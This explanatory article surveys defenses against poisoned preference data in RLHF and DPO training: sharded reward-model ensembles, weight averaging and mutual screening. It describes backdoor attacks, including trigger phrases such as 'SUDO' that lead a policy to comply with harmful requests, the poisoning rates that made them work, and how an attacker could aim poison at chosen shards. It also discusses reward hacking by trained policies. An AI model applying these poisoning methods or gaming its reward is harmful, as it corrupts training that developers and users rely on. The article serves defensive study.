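# Partitioned Training and Reward-Model Ensembles as Defenses Against Poisoned Preference Data

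## Preference data, how it is poisoned, and what splitting it is meant to achieve

Partitioned training is a defense against tampering with the data that developers use to teach a language model which responses people prefer. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines the models' outputs by a fixed rule such as a majority vote. A few bad records can then corrupt only a few of the models. The approach goes back to Deep Partition Aggregation, a 2020 method for classifiers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended it to models that generate text, including models tuned on preferences.

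Preference data consists of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to use them, known as RLHF. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they tune the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn high scores. Many current models are also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a rule sets the reward without outside preference labels.

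### Where the comparisons come from

In the usual procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the developer samples two answers to each prompt from the instruction-tuned model and human labelers pick the better one. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), members of the public typed a request on the Arena platform and voted for one of two websites built by two unnamed models; 6,858 votes remained after filtering. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a large language model did the labeling, which is cheaper than paying people. Developers also train on pools of comparisons that others have collected, and they cannot vouch for every label in them. The reward model in *RightDiff* (2026), for example, draws on about 109,000 comparisons from four public sources.

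Honest labels are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses side by side and said which they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and the task is fairly subjective (how an assistant should use what it remembers about someone), but the result suggests why screening is hard, since a single malicious label looks much like an ordinary change of mind.

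### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $s(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeler prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,A)}}{e^{s(x,A)} + e^{s(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(s(x,A) - s(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(s(x, \text{preferred}) - s(x, \text{rejected}))$ over all $N$ comparisons. Suppose A currently leads by 1. A label in favor of A adds 0.31 to the sum and a label in favor of B adds 1.31, so a flipped label pushes the two scores together and, with enough others like it, past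 each other. The average takes no account of who supplied a label.

The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as 102 and 101. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons among a fixed set of items determine their scores up to one added constant, provided that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. In preference data, the two responses normally answer the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy.

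Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the responses, so the choice of constant is harmless when a developer uses only one model. It becomes a problem when a developer combines several, because two models can both score response A above response B while their scores differ by a hundred points. Some developers shift each model's scores so that they average zero on every prompt.

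### From scores to a policy

In RLHF the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy toward higher scores. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[s(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the instruction-tuned model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy tends to drift toward text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate. A poisoned comparison takes an indirect path here: it has to distort the reward model first, and the distortion then has to survive the reinforcement learning.

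Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best policy for the objective above satisfies

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a loss written entirely in terms of the policy. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model, and each comparison directly affects the policy.

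### What an attacker can change

Preference poisoning means altering the comparisons to change what the trained model does. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to do this, through fake annotator accounts, malware that submits answers in a real user's name, and bribes to hired annotators. Attackers can also use public datasets, a route that Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues study in *Best-of-Venom* (2024).

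Someone with this kind of access can insert comparisons, delete them, flip their labels or rewrite their text. Wu and colleagues let their attacker only flip labels, the most restricted option, reasoning that annotators usually see pairs that someone else has chosen. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write responses that praised or attacked a named entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, then inserted new comparisons containing those responses, equal to 1–5% of the original data. An attacker could also add a phrase to an existing prompt, or delete the examples that teach a model to refuse a certain request.

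Researchers count these changes differently. Ghitu and Wicker define the attacker's budget as the number of items that appear in only one of the two versions of the dataset. An insertion or a deletion therefore counts as one, while a flip, strictly speaking, counts as two because it removes one item and adds another. Budgets from different papers need to be converted before they can be compared.

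In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyze DPO for log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each response's probability. They prove that flipping a preference label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the policy's current parameters. The attacker must then find a small set of flips whose vectors add up to the required shift. Each vector has length at most $2\beta$, so the minimum number of flips grows in proportion to the size of that shift. This analysis doesn't carry over to general neural networks, where the effect of a flip depends on the current parameters.

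One possible goal of an attacker is general degradation, which means making the model worse or more expensive to run on ordinary inputs. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels, choosing flips that favored long responses. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe responses from harmful ones fell by only about one percentage point, but the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%.

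The other goal is a backdoor, unwanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who ends prompts with the word "SUDO" and marks the more harmful response as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. Accuracy held up on clean prompts, so a developer who tested only those would not notice the backdoor. Getting the backdoor into the policy required poisoning about 5% of the data. Some attacks, such as promoting one particular response without a trigger, fit neither description well.

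### How little poison it can take

The most extreme result came from promotion of that kind. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model from LLaMA-7B on a safety dataset of 30,000 items and targeted the response that a clean reward model scored lowest. They flipped the comparisons whose losing response most resembled the target. With 0.3% of the data flipped, roughly 90 labels, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. This was a single run, and the dataset contains many near-identical responses, which made each flip unusually effective. The damage carried over to the policy. After RLHF, the policy chose a randomly selected target response 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5%, compared with less than 1% with no attack.

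Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used DPO to plant a backdoor triggered by the ordinary sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." In a small Qwen3 model, flipping 1.5% of the comparisons made the policy comply with 92.8% of harmful requests that carried the trigger, and flipping 2% made it comply with all of them. Flipping even 5% had almost no effect on its own when training used a reward model and PPO. The PPO attack worked much better on larger models when the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in the earlier instruction-tuning data. This matters for any defense that splits only the comparisons, because every model in the ensemble may start from the same instruction-tuned network and inherit its flaws.

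DPO is not always this easy to poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the comparisons produced attack success rates of only 30% on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model, even though both models had learned the poisoned preference on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. This is probably because DPO raises the probability of one response relative to another, so the policy may still rarely write the favored response. The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs therefore varies considerably with the data, the model and the target behavior, and a developer cannot infer a safe threshold from any one experiment.

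Cleaning the data first did not help much. Wu and colleagues tried removing statistical outliers, removing the highest-loss comparisons, and adding noise to the labels. In the language-model setting, none of the three made a significant difference to the best attacks, even at 0.3% poisoning.

### Five shards, one of them corrupted

Partitioned training does not require the developer to find the bad comparisons. Suppose the developer splits $N = 1{,}000$ comparisons into $k = 5$ disjoint shards of $n = N/k = 200$ and trains one reward model on each shard. Each reward model then scores two candidate responses to a prompt, a refusal A and a set of harmful instructions B, and votes for the one it scores higher. On clean data, all five vote for A.

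An attacker now flips ten labels, all of which happen to be in the third shard. At worst, the third reward model votes for B. The other four were trained on no poisoned comparisons and vote as before, so A wins four to one. If one reward model had been fitted to all 1,000 comparisons, including the ten flipped ones, it might still have chosen A, but nobody could have proved that in advance.

The argument treats the third shard's model as fully controlled by the attacker. It relies on a worst-case shard assumption, that a single changed comparison is enough to give the attacker this control. The assumption is surely too pessimistic most of the time, since one odd label among 200 seldom reverses a score, but it means the proof needs no theory of how neural networks respond to bad data.

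The damage an attacker can do depends on how many shards they reach. Ten flipped comparisons in one shard can change only one vote, while three flips in three different shards could change three votes and therefore the outcome. A unanimous five-model vote between two responses can survive two changed comparisons, a four-to-one vote can survive one, and a three-to-two vote can survive none. This number is the output's certified radius $r$, and a general vote-counting theorem gives it for any number of shards.

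To guarantee that a majority vote withstands the 90 flips in the attack by Wu and colleagues, whichever shards they fall in, the vote must be unanimous across at least 181 shards. Dividing 30,000 comparisons among 181 shards leaves about 166 for each reward model, which is very little to learn from.

### Certificates, averages and measurements

Let $F_D(x)$ be the ensemble's output on input $x$ after training on dataset $D$. A certificate of radius $r$ for that output is a proof that $F_{D'}(x) = F_D(x)$ for every dataset $D'$ within $r$ changes of $D$. Ghitu and Wicker's proof holds even if the attacker knows the data, the architecture, the training order and the settings. It also holds if $D$ is already poisoned. If $D$ contains at most $r$ malicious changes, the original clean dataset is one of the $D'$, so the ensemble returns what it would have returned without the attack. A certified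 output can still be bad, because if five shard models all agree on the same wrong answer, the certificate has the largest radius available.

Unlike a certificate, which applies to a single prompt, a guarantee about average quality might bound how far the policy's expected reward over some distribution of prompts falls below the best achievable when a given share of the comparisons is corrupt. Such a bound can hold even if a backdoor works every time its trigger appears, because a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million barely changes the average. If 70% of test prompts have certificates, nothing is proven about the other 30% or about the overall quality of the responses.

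Ghitu and Wicker report that splitting the data and voting cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but it does not bound what a different attacker could do, such as one who knows about the shards and spreads the poison across as many as possible. Measured results can also be better than any certificate would suggest, because certificates assume the worst case, in which every poisoned shard is captured, and real poison often fails to capture a shard.

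## Why an ensemble trained on the same comparisons gives no guarantee

Most developers who want several reward models train them all on the full dataset, so that each model learns from all $N$ comparisons. They vary only the random seed, the starting weights or the training settings. The members of this same-data ensemble can still vote, but the proof no longer applies to their votes.

A partitioned ensemble can withstand a few changed comparisons because each one is in only one member's training data. When all members train on the same comparisons, the same worst-case assumption means that one change could flip every vote, so the certified radius is zero however many members agree. Certifying a larger radius would require a proof, separate from the vote count, that limits how much one comparison can change a trained network.

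A same-data ensemble might still resist poison in practice. Most of the evidence on this comes from work on a different problem, reward hacking.

### Scattered errors and shared ones

Reward hacking happens when a policy, trained to raise its score, learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. This can happen even when annotators label every comparison honestly, because the reward model is trained on limited data and some of its scores for unfamiliar responses are too high. The score then keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

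Ensembles help because models trained from different seeds tend to guess differently. Write member $i$'s error on a response as $b + u_i$, where $b$ is the part that all members share and $u_i$ is the member's own part, independent of the others and with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $M$ members has the error

$$b + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} u_i,$$

and the variance of the second term is $\sigma^2/M$. Five members cut the typical size of the individual errors by more than half. The shared error $b$ stays the same for any number of members.

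Random label noise mostly adds to the individual part. Suppose 90% of labelers prefer response A to response B, and a random 25% of all labels are then flipped. The recorded share for A falls to $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%$. A reward model with enough data still ranks A first, although the gap between the scores shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. A stays first at any random flip rate below 50%. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in trained reward models. Flipping a random 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogue comparisons, lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and one model stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% flipped. The average score gap halved at 16% random flips in that model and at 33% in a larger one.

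Chosen poison works differently because the attacker concentrates it. Suppose 90 of 30,000 comparisons contain a rare trigger phrase, and all 90 mark the harmful response as better. They make up only 0.3% of the data, but they are the model's only evidence about that phrase. A reward model that learns to favor harmful responses after the trigger has fitted its data correctly, and a second model with a different seed will learn the same preference, so the poison goes into $b$. This is why a model can withstand 25% random noise and still be compromised by the 0.3% of chosen flips that Wu and colleagues used.

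### Ensembles built against reward hacking

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final scoring layer. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, labeling the comparisons and later grading the policy. The ensemble members had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments.

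They compared three ways to combine the scores. One took the mean. Another, worst-case optimization, took the lowest of the five. The last, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[s_i(x,y)\big].$$

With clean labels, all three rules beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% in best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses (up to 12,500 in this experiment) and the reward model picks one. Coste and colleagues then mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. The gain rose to roughly 75%, but the mean now overoptimized, while the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty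 of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

These are good results against random noise, but the runs included no poison chosen by an attacker. Coste and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score works as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward. The variance penalty works when the members disagree about a bad response. If all five have learned the same trigger, these rules would both fail, because no member gives the harmful response a low score and there is little disagreement to penalize.

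Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when scoring 16 new responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

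The extra diversity improved results on a task of summarizing Reddit posts. Summaries picked by the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles of five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. A still larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, judged which summaries were better.

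Even the more diverse ensembles shared some errors. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward measured factual accuracy, every member pushed the policy toward short summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy's outputs had moved far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

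The experiments tested neither label noise nor poisoning. Still, if members pretrained with different seeds share a preference for lists that the labels barely support, they will probably also share a preference that dozens of poisoned labels directly support, because they all train on the same comparisons.

Splitting the comparisons doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Eisenstein and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, then used one to train a policy and the other to check it. The two models shared pretraining data, which probably made their errors more alike and the hacking look milder than it was. Shard models that start from the same network would have the same weakness.

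### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the members' weights into a single network. This works only if all members start from the same pretrained model, because averaging good networks that started from different ones usually produces a bad network. The members were trained on the same comparisons in different orders and with slightly different settings, and some started from different checkpoints of the instruction-tuning run. On clean data, a policy trained with six averaged reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time.

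For the noise test, Ramé and colleagues swapped a random 25% of the training labels and trained two reward models on the result. Averaging the two models' scores did not reduce memorization of the swapped labels, but averaging their weights did, and it also gave better accuracy on summaries from new policies.

A simplified two-layer network illustrates why averaging weights suppresses rarely learned features more than averaging scores does. The lower layer either detects feature $j$ or misses it, and the upper layer gives the feature a weight only if the lower layer detects it. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a training run learns the feature. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature an influence proportional to $p_j$. Averaging the weights averages each layer separately before the two are multiplied, so the influence is proportional to $p_j^2$. A feature that one run in ten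 learns keeps 10% of its influence under score averaging and 1% under weight averaging. Memorized random errors are rarely learned features, because each run memorizes somewhat different ones.

Weight averaging scales each feature by $p_j^2$, so a feature that every run learns ($p_j = 1$) keeps its full strength. A trigger that reliably predicts the label in the poisoned comparisons may well be such a feature. Averaging would then preserve the trigger while weakening honest features that only some runs learn. For example, a feature with $p_j = 0.8$ would drop to 0.64. Ramé and colleagues did not test deliberate poisoning, but they acknowledge a similar limit with honest data. If each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the averaged model probably will too.

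Later designs have mostly continued to aim at reducing reward hacking and the computing resources ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several expert sub-networks into one reward model, describes less resource-intensive ensembles whose members share a single network and differ only in their final layers or in small sets of added weights. These members share most of their parameters as well as their data.

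### Two reward models that screen each other's data

A different approach uses a second model to decide which comparisons to trust. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains two reward models side by side using Collaborative Reward Modeling. In each batch, each model selects the comparisons on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. The remaining 20–30% go unused in that update. Each pass through the data also runs from easy comparisons to hard ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

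With a random 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, the method scored 74.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while ordinary training scored 64.4%. The gain was only about one point on HH-RLHF's own test comparisons. Using two models instead of one was not the main reason for the improvement. With no labels flipped, one ordinary reward model scored 66.5% on RewardBench, and an ensemble of two independently trained models scored 68.8%. The two models that screened each other's data scored 76.4% and 77.6%.

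The screen relies on bad comparisons having a high loss. Random flips usually do, because they contradict the rest of the data. In the 40% noise test, 83% of the comparisons with the highest losses had been flipped. But comparisons that an attacker chooses to poison need not contradict the others. If all the comparisons containing a trigger point the same way, a model can fit them easily, and their loss falls. This may partly explain why removing high-loss comparisons did so little against the attacks by Wu and colleagues.

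Zhang and colleagues propose having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data to decide what share to discard. This can reveal a 40% noise rate, but if an attacker flipped 90 chosen comparisons out of 30,000, the sample of 1,500 would contain only four or five of them, hidden among perhaps several hundred ordinary disagreements. Zhang and colleagues tested only random flips. Their design also cannot support a vote-counting certificate, because a single poisoned comparison can reach both models.

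### The nearest test of a planted pattern

A search of work since 2025 found no direct test of a same-data reward-model ensemble against a planted backdoor. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) has the closest experiment, but there the pattern came from the policy's own responses and the labels were not falsified.

Hahm and colleagues trained a language model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI" or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a comparison. In 41% of the comparisons only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The word therefore predicted which answer won, even though no one had flipped a label.

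The reward models were then tested on pairs of answers that differed only in the keyword. A single reward model trained on the earlier comparisons scored the "AI" version higher 76.9% of the time. A WARM model, made by averaging the weights of several reward models trained on those same comparisons, scored it higher 96.8% of the time. Training a policy with PPO on the WARM model's rewards raised the share of responses containing "AI" to 100%. These results fit the $p_j^2$ argument, in which weight averaging keeps whatever every run learns, but this is one experiment, and several details of training could have contributed to the gap between the two reward models.

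Four public reward models from other developers preferred the "AI" version in only 13–30% of the same pairs, so the preference came from the comparisons. Partitioning this dataset would not have helped, because the pattern was in 41% of the comparisons, so every shard of reasonable size would contain it. In a separate test with single reward models, mixing just 5% of such comparisons into ordinary data produced a similar increase in the keyword under best-of-$n$ sampling.

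A same-data ensemble is most likely to help against an attack that barely works. If the data contains just enough poison to teach the trigger, some seeds may learn it and others may not, and a vote or a disagreement penalty could then block the harmful response. If three runs in ten learned the trigger, weight averaging would cut its influence to 9%. None of these experiments measured how often seeds split this way, and an attacker who can add more poisoned comparisons can probably make more runs learn the trigger.

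## Dividing the comparisons into shards

For a partitioned ensemble to have a guarantee, changing one comparison must change only one shard. Many ordinary ways of splitting a dataset fail this test. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a procedure that passes it, known as DPA. They designed it for image classifiers, but it carries over to comparisons in five steps:

1. Choose the unit in which to count the attacker's changes, such as one comparison or all the comparisons on one prompt.
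2. Compute a hash of each unit, which is a number that a fixed rule derives from the unit's content. Divide it by $k$, and the remainder is the shard number.
3. Sort the comparisons within each shard, so that their order of arrival has no effect.
4. Fix the random seed and all other training settings in advance.
5. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange between the models.

Levine and Feizi hashed an image by adding up its pixel values. For text, a developer can use a standard cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which spreads items almost evenly across the shards.

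An inserted comparison then goes into only one shard, so the models trained on the other $k-1$ shards don't change. After $q$ insertions or deletions, at most $q$ ensemble members differ, and DPA's vote-counting theorem converts this bound into a certified radius.

### Assigning each comparison by its content alone

Levine and Feizi strictly require only that the hash depend on nothing but the item itself. If a developer instead assigns 1,000 comparisons to five shards in turn, an attacker who inserts one comparison at the top of the file pushes every later comparison into the next shard, and all five shards change. Shuffling first with a fixed seed doesn't help, because a shuffle of 1,001 items generally differs from a shuffle of 1,000. Sorting first doesn't help either, because the attacker can write a comparison that sorts to the top. The certified radius is zero with any of these methods.

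The number of shards, $k$, must be constant for the same reason. If the developer sets $k$ by dividing $N$ by a preferred shard size, one extra comparison could change $k$ and reassign almost all the comparisons.

Hashing makes the shards uneven. With 1,000 comparisons and five shards, a shard's size typically differs from the average of 200 by about 13. Levine and Feizi compared hashed shards with equal ones in a variant of DPA that allows both. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they used 3,000 shards of about 20 images each, and hashing lowered the members' average accuracy from 57.7% to 55.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, hashing lowered it by half a percentage point or less.

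Cleaning the data before the split can also break the guarantee. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, illustrates the usual steps. It lower-cases each prompt, strips spaces and punctuation, and removes exact repeats, then groups prompts with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. Lower-casing is harmless because it treats each prompt separately. But with grouping, whether a prompt is kept depends on which others are present, so one inserted prompt could displace honest prompts in several shards.

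*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) showed how large this effect can be for differential privacy, a guarantee that limits the influence of any one training item. The researchers added 256 near-copies of a single CIFAR-10 image. Deduplication would remove the copies only if the original was present, so taking out that one image changed 256 items in the cleaned dataset. The standard analysis put the privacy loss at no more than 1, but the attack showed that it was at least 7.5.

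There are two ways to repair this. A developer who can prove that changing one submitted comparison changes at most $c$ cleaned ones can still claim a radius of $r/c$, rounded down. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) takes a similar approach to privacy, calculating how much deduplication, rescaling and other common steps weaken the guarantee. The simpler repair is to clean each shard separately after the split. This works because any shard that contains a changed comparison already counts as lost under the worst-case shard assumption. Levine and Feizi did this with the constants that normalize image brightness, which the code they started from had computed on the whole training set.

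Large curation pipelines are harder to repair. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) selected 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million, partly by using reward models trained on some comparisons to decide which others to keep. A developer could hash the selected 26 million into shards, but the certificate would then cover only changes made after the selection. One malicious submission to the original pool might have altered the selection in every shard.

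### What counts as one change

Preference datasets often store a comparison as a prompt, followed by the preferred response and then the rejected one. Flipping the label swaps the two responses, which is how *TPO* (2026) created the poisoned data for its experiments. If the hash covers the whole record, the swap changes the hash. The original record then disappears from one shard and the flipped record usually appears in another, so a single flip can corrupt two members.

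To avoid this, the developer can put the two responses in alphabetical order before hashing and leave the label out. A flip doesn't change the prompt or the unordered pair of responses, so the comparison stays in its shard. A unanimous vote of five members, which has a radius of 2, then withstands two flips instead of the one it would withstand with the label in the hash.

Leaving the label out also means that when two annotators disagree about the same pair, both records go to the same shard. Levine and Feizi point out that any number of label changes to the same item can then count as a single change.

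A developer can go further and hash only the prompt. In the data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, as Lambert describes. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and hashing only the prompt puts them all in one shard. Hashing the pair as well would spread them across about 17 of 20 shards on average, so one dishonest ranking could corrupt most of the ensemble.

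The table shows the largest number of shards that each kind of change can reach, assuming that there are enough shards.

| Change | Hash of the whole record | Hash of prompt and unordered pair | Hash of prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert or delete one comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip one label | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite one response in a comparison | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rewrite the prompt of one comparison | 2 | 2 | 2 |
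| Flip all 36 labels from one ranking of nine | 72 | 36 | 1 |

Hashing by prompt makes the shards more uneven, because a prompt with hundreds of comparisons puts them all in one shard. But it probably loses little information, since comparisons on the same prompt are highly correlated. Prompts recur in public data. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), one held-out set of 24,806 comparisons covered 14,662 distinct prompts, and 2,245 of the comparisons used a prompt that also appeared elsewhere in the data. Hashing by prompt therefore looks like the better default, although it gives no extra protection against an attacker who spreads flips across many prompts.

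Near-duplicates complicate both methods, because adding a full stop to a prompt changes its hash. Removing punctuation and capitalization before hashing, as *RMGAP* does before it looks for repeats, puts these trivial variants in the same shard. Paraphrases will still be spread across shards, so one malicious idea in 50 wordings can reach 50 shards. The certificate remains valid because it counts each paraphrase as a separate change.

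Grouping paraphrases by clustering the dataset would make each assignment depend on the other items. A developer could instead choose $k$ reference prompts in advance and assign each prompt to the one nearest in meaning. That rule uses only the prompt's content, so the proof still holds. However, each shard would then cover a narrow range of topics, and most members would vote on subjects absent from their preference training.

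### An attacker who chooses the shard

An attacker who knows the hash rule can choose which shard a new comparison goes into by making small edits to its text until the hash gives that shard. This takes about $k$ attempts on average and almost no computing time. An attacker who can only flip labels can't move comparisons, but can look up which shard each one is in and use that to choose which labels to flip.

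This doesn't weaken the certificate, which already covers the case where every change reaches a different shard. But the defender no longer benefits from chance placement. Twenty poisoned comparisons placed at random among 20 shards would reach about 13 of them, while an attacker who can choose the shards can reach all 20. If capturing a member takes five poisoned comparisons, the attacker can also place exactly five in each of as many shards as the budget allows.

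Mixing a secret key into the hash would prevent an attacker from choosing which shards the poisoned comparisons land in, provided that the developer picks the key before seeing the data and keeps it secret. This adds almost no computation, and the certificate remains valid even if the key leaks.

An attacker could also flood one shard with thousands of comparisons. This would corrupt only one member, but it might make that member very slow to train. Fixing the number of training steps prevents the slowdown. Ghitu and Wicker split the HH-RLHF dialogue comparisons into 20 shards and trained each member for 250 steps, one-twentieth of the 5,000 steps they used for a single model trained on all the data. The number of steps must not depend on the total $N$, because one insertion would then change the training of every member.

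### Making the training repeatable

The proof treats each trained model as a function of its shard's contents, so training on the same shard twice must give the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted each shard and fixed its random seed. They used the shard's number as the seed, rather than one seed for all members, because members with the same seed tended to make the same mistakes. In the MNIST variant with 3,000 shards, distinct seeds raised the ensemble's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.9%, even though the average member became slightly less accurate.

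Fixing the seed isn't enough to make training deterministic for a language model trained on graphics processors (GPUs). Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, call determinism "hardly an issue" because developers can make most classification algorithms deterministic, which is reasonable for small image classifiers. But computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. In an example from *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adding $10^{-6}$ to $10^8$ in single precision and then subtracting $10^8$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives $10^{-6}$. The many units of a GPU add their partial results in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026)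 cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights can lead to a vastly different final model.

Forcing a fixed order slows training. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation of the attention step in language models, the deterministic mode can reduce the speed of the backward pass, which computes the gradients, by 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues used better scheduling to make the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. For the newer FlashAttention-4, *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a slowdown of up to 25%. A developer who wants to repeat a run exactly also has to keep the same hardware and software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that exact repeatability doesn't generally extend to other types of GPU or other framework versions.

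A developer who skips all this still keeps part of the guarantee. If the members train separately, the rounding errors in training on one shard don't depend on the comparisons in another, so an attacker has no influence over members whose shards they haven't altered. But the developer can no longer claim that the ensemble would have given exactly the same output on clean data, since even a second run on identical data might give a different one. An outside auditor also couldn't rebuild a member and check its vote.

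### Splitting only the labels

Splitting the data leaves each ensemble member with little to learn from, but if the attacker can change only labels, the rest of the data doesn't need to be split. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case, semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA), gives every member all the images without labels, plus the labels for one shard. Because the attacker can't change the images, the developer can also sort them and assign them to shards in turn, which makes the shards equal in size.

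Training every member on all the images would take a lot of computation, so Levine and Feizi trained one network on the unlabeled images to turn each image into a list of useful features. All the members shared this network, and each needed only a small classifier that took those features as input and was trained on the member's own labels.

The table compares their results. The certified size is the number of changes at which half the test images still have a correct, certified classification. DPA counts insertions and deletions of images, while SS-DPA counts label flips, so the two columns measure protection against different attackers.

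| Dataset | Shards | DPA certified size | DPA accuracy | SS-DPA certified size | SS-DPA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 485 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 645 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 124 | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 392 | 89.0% |

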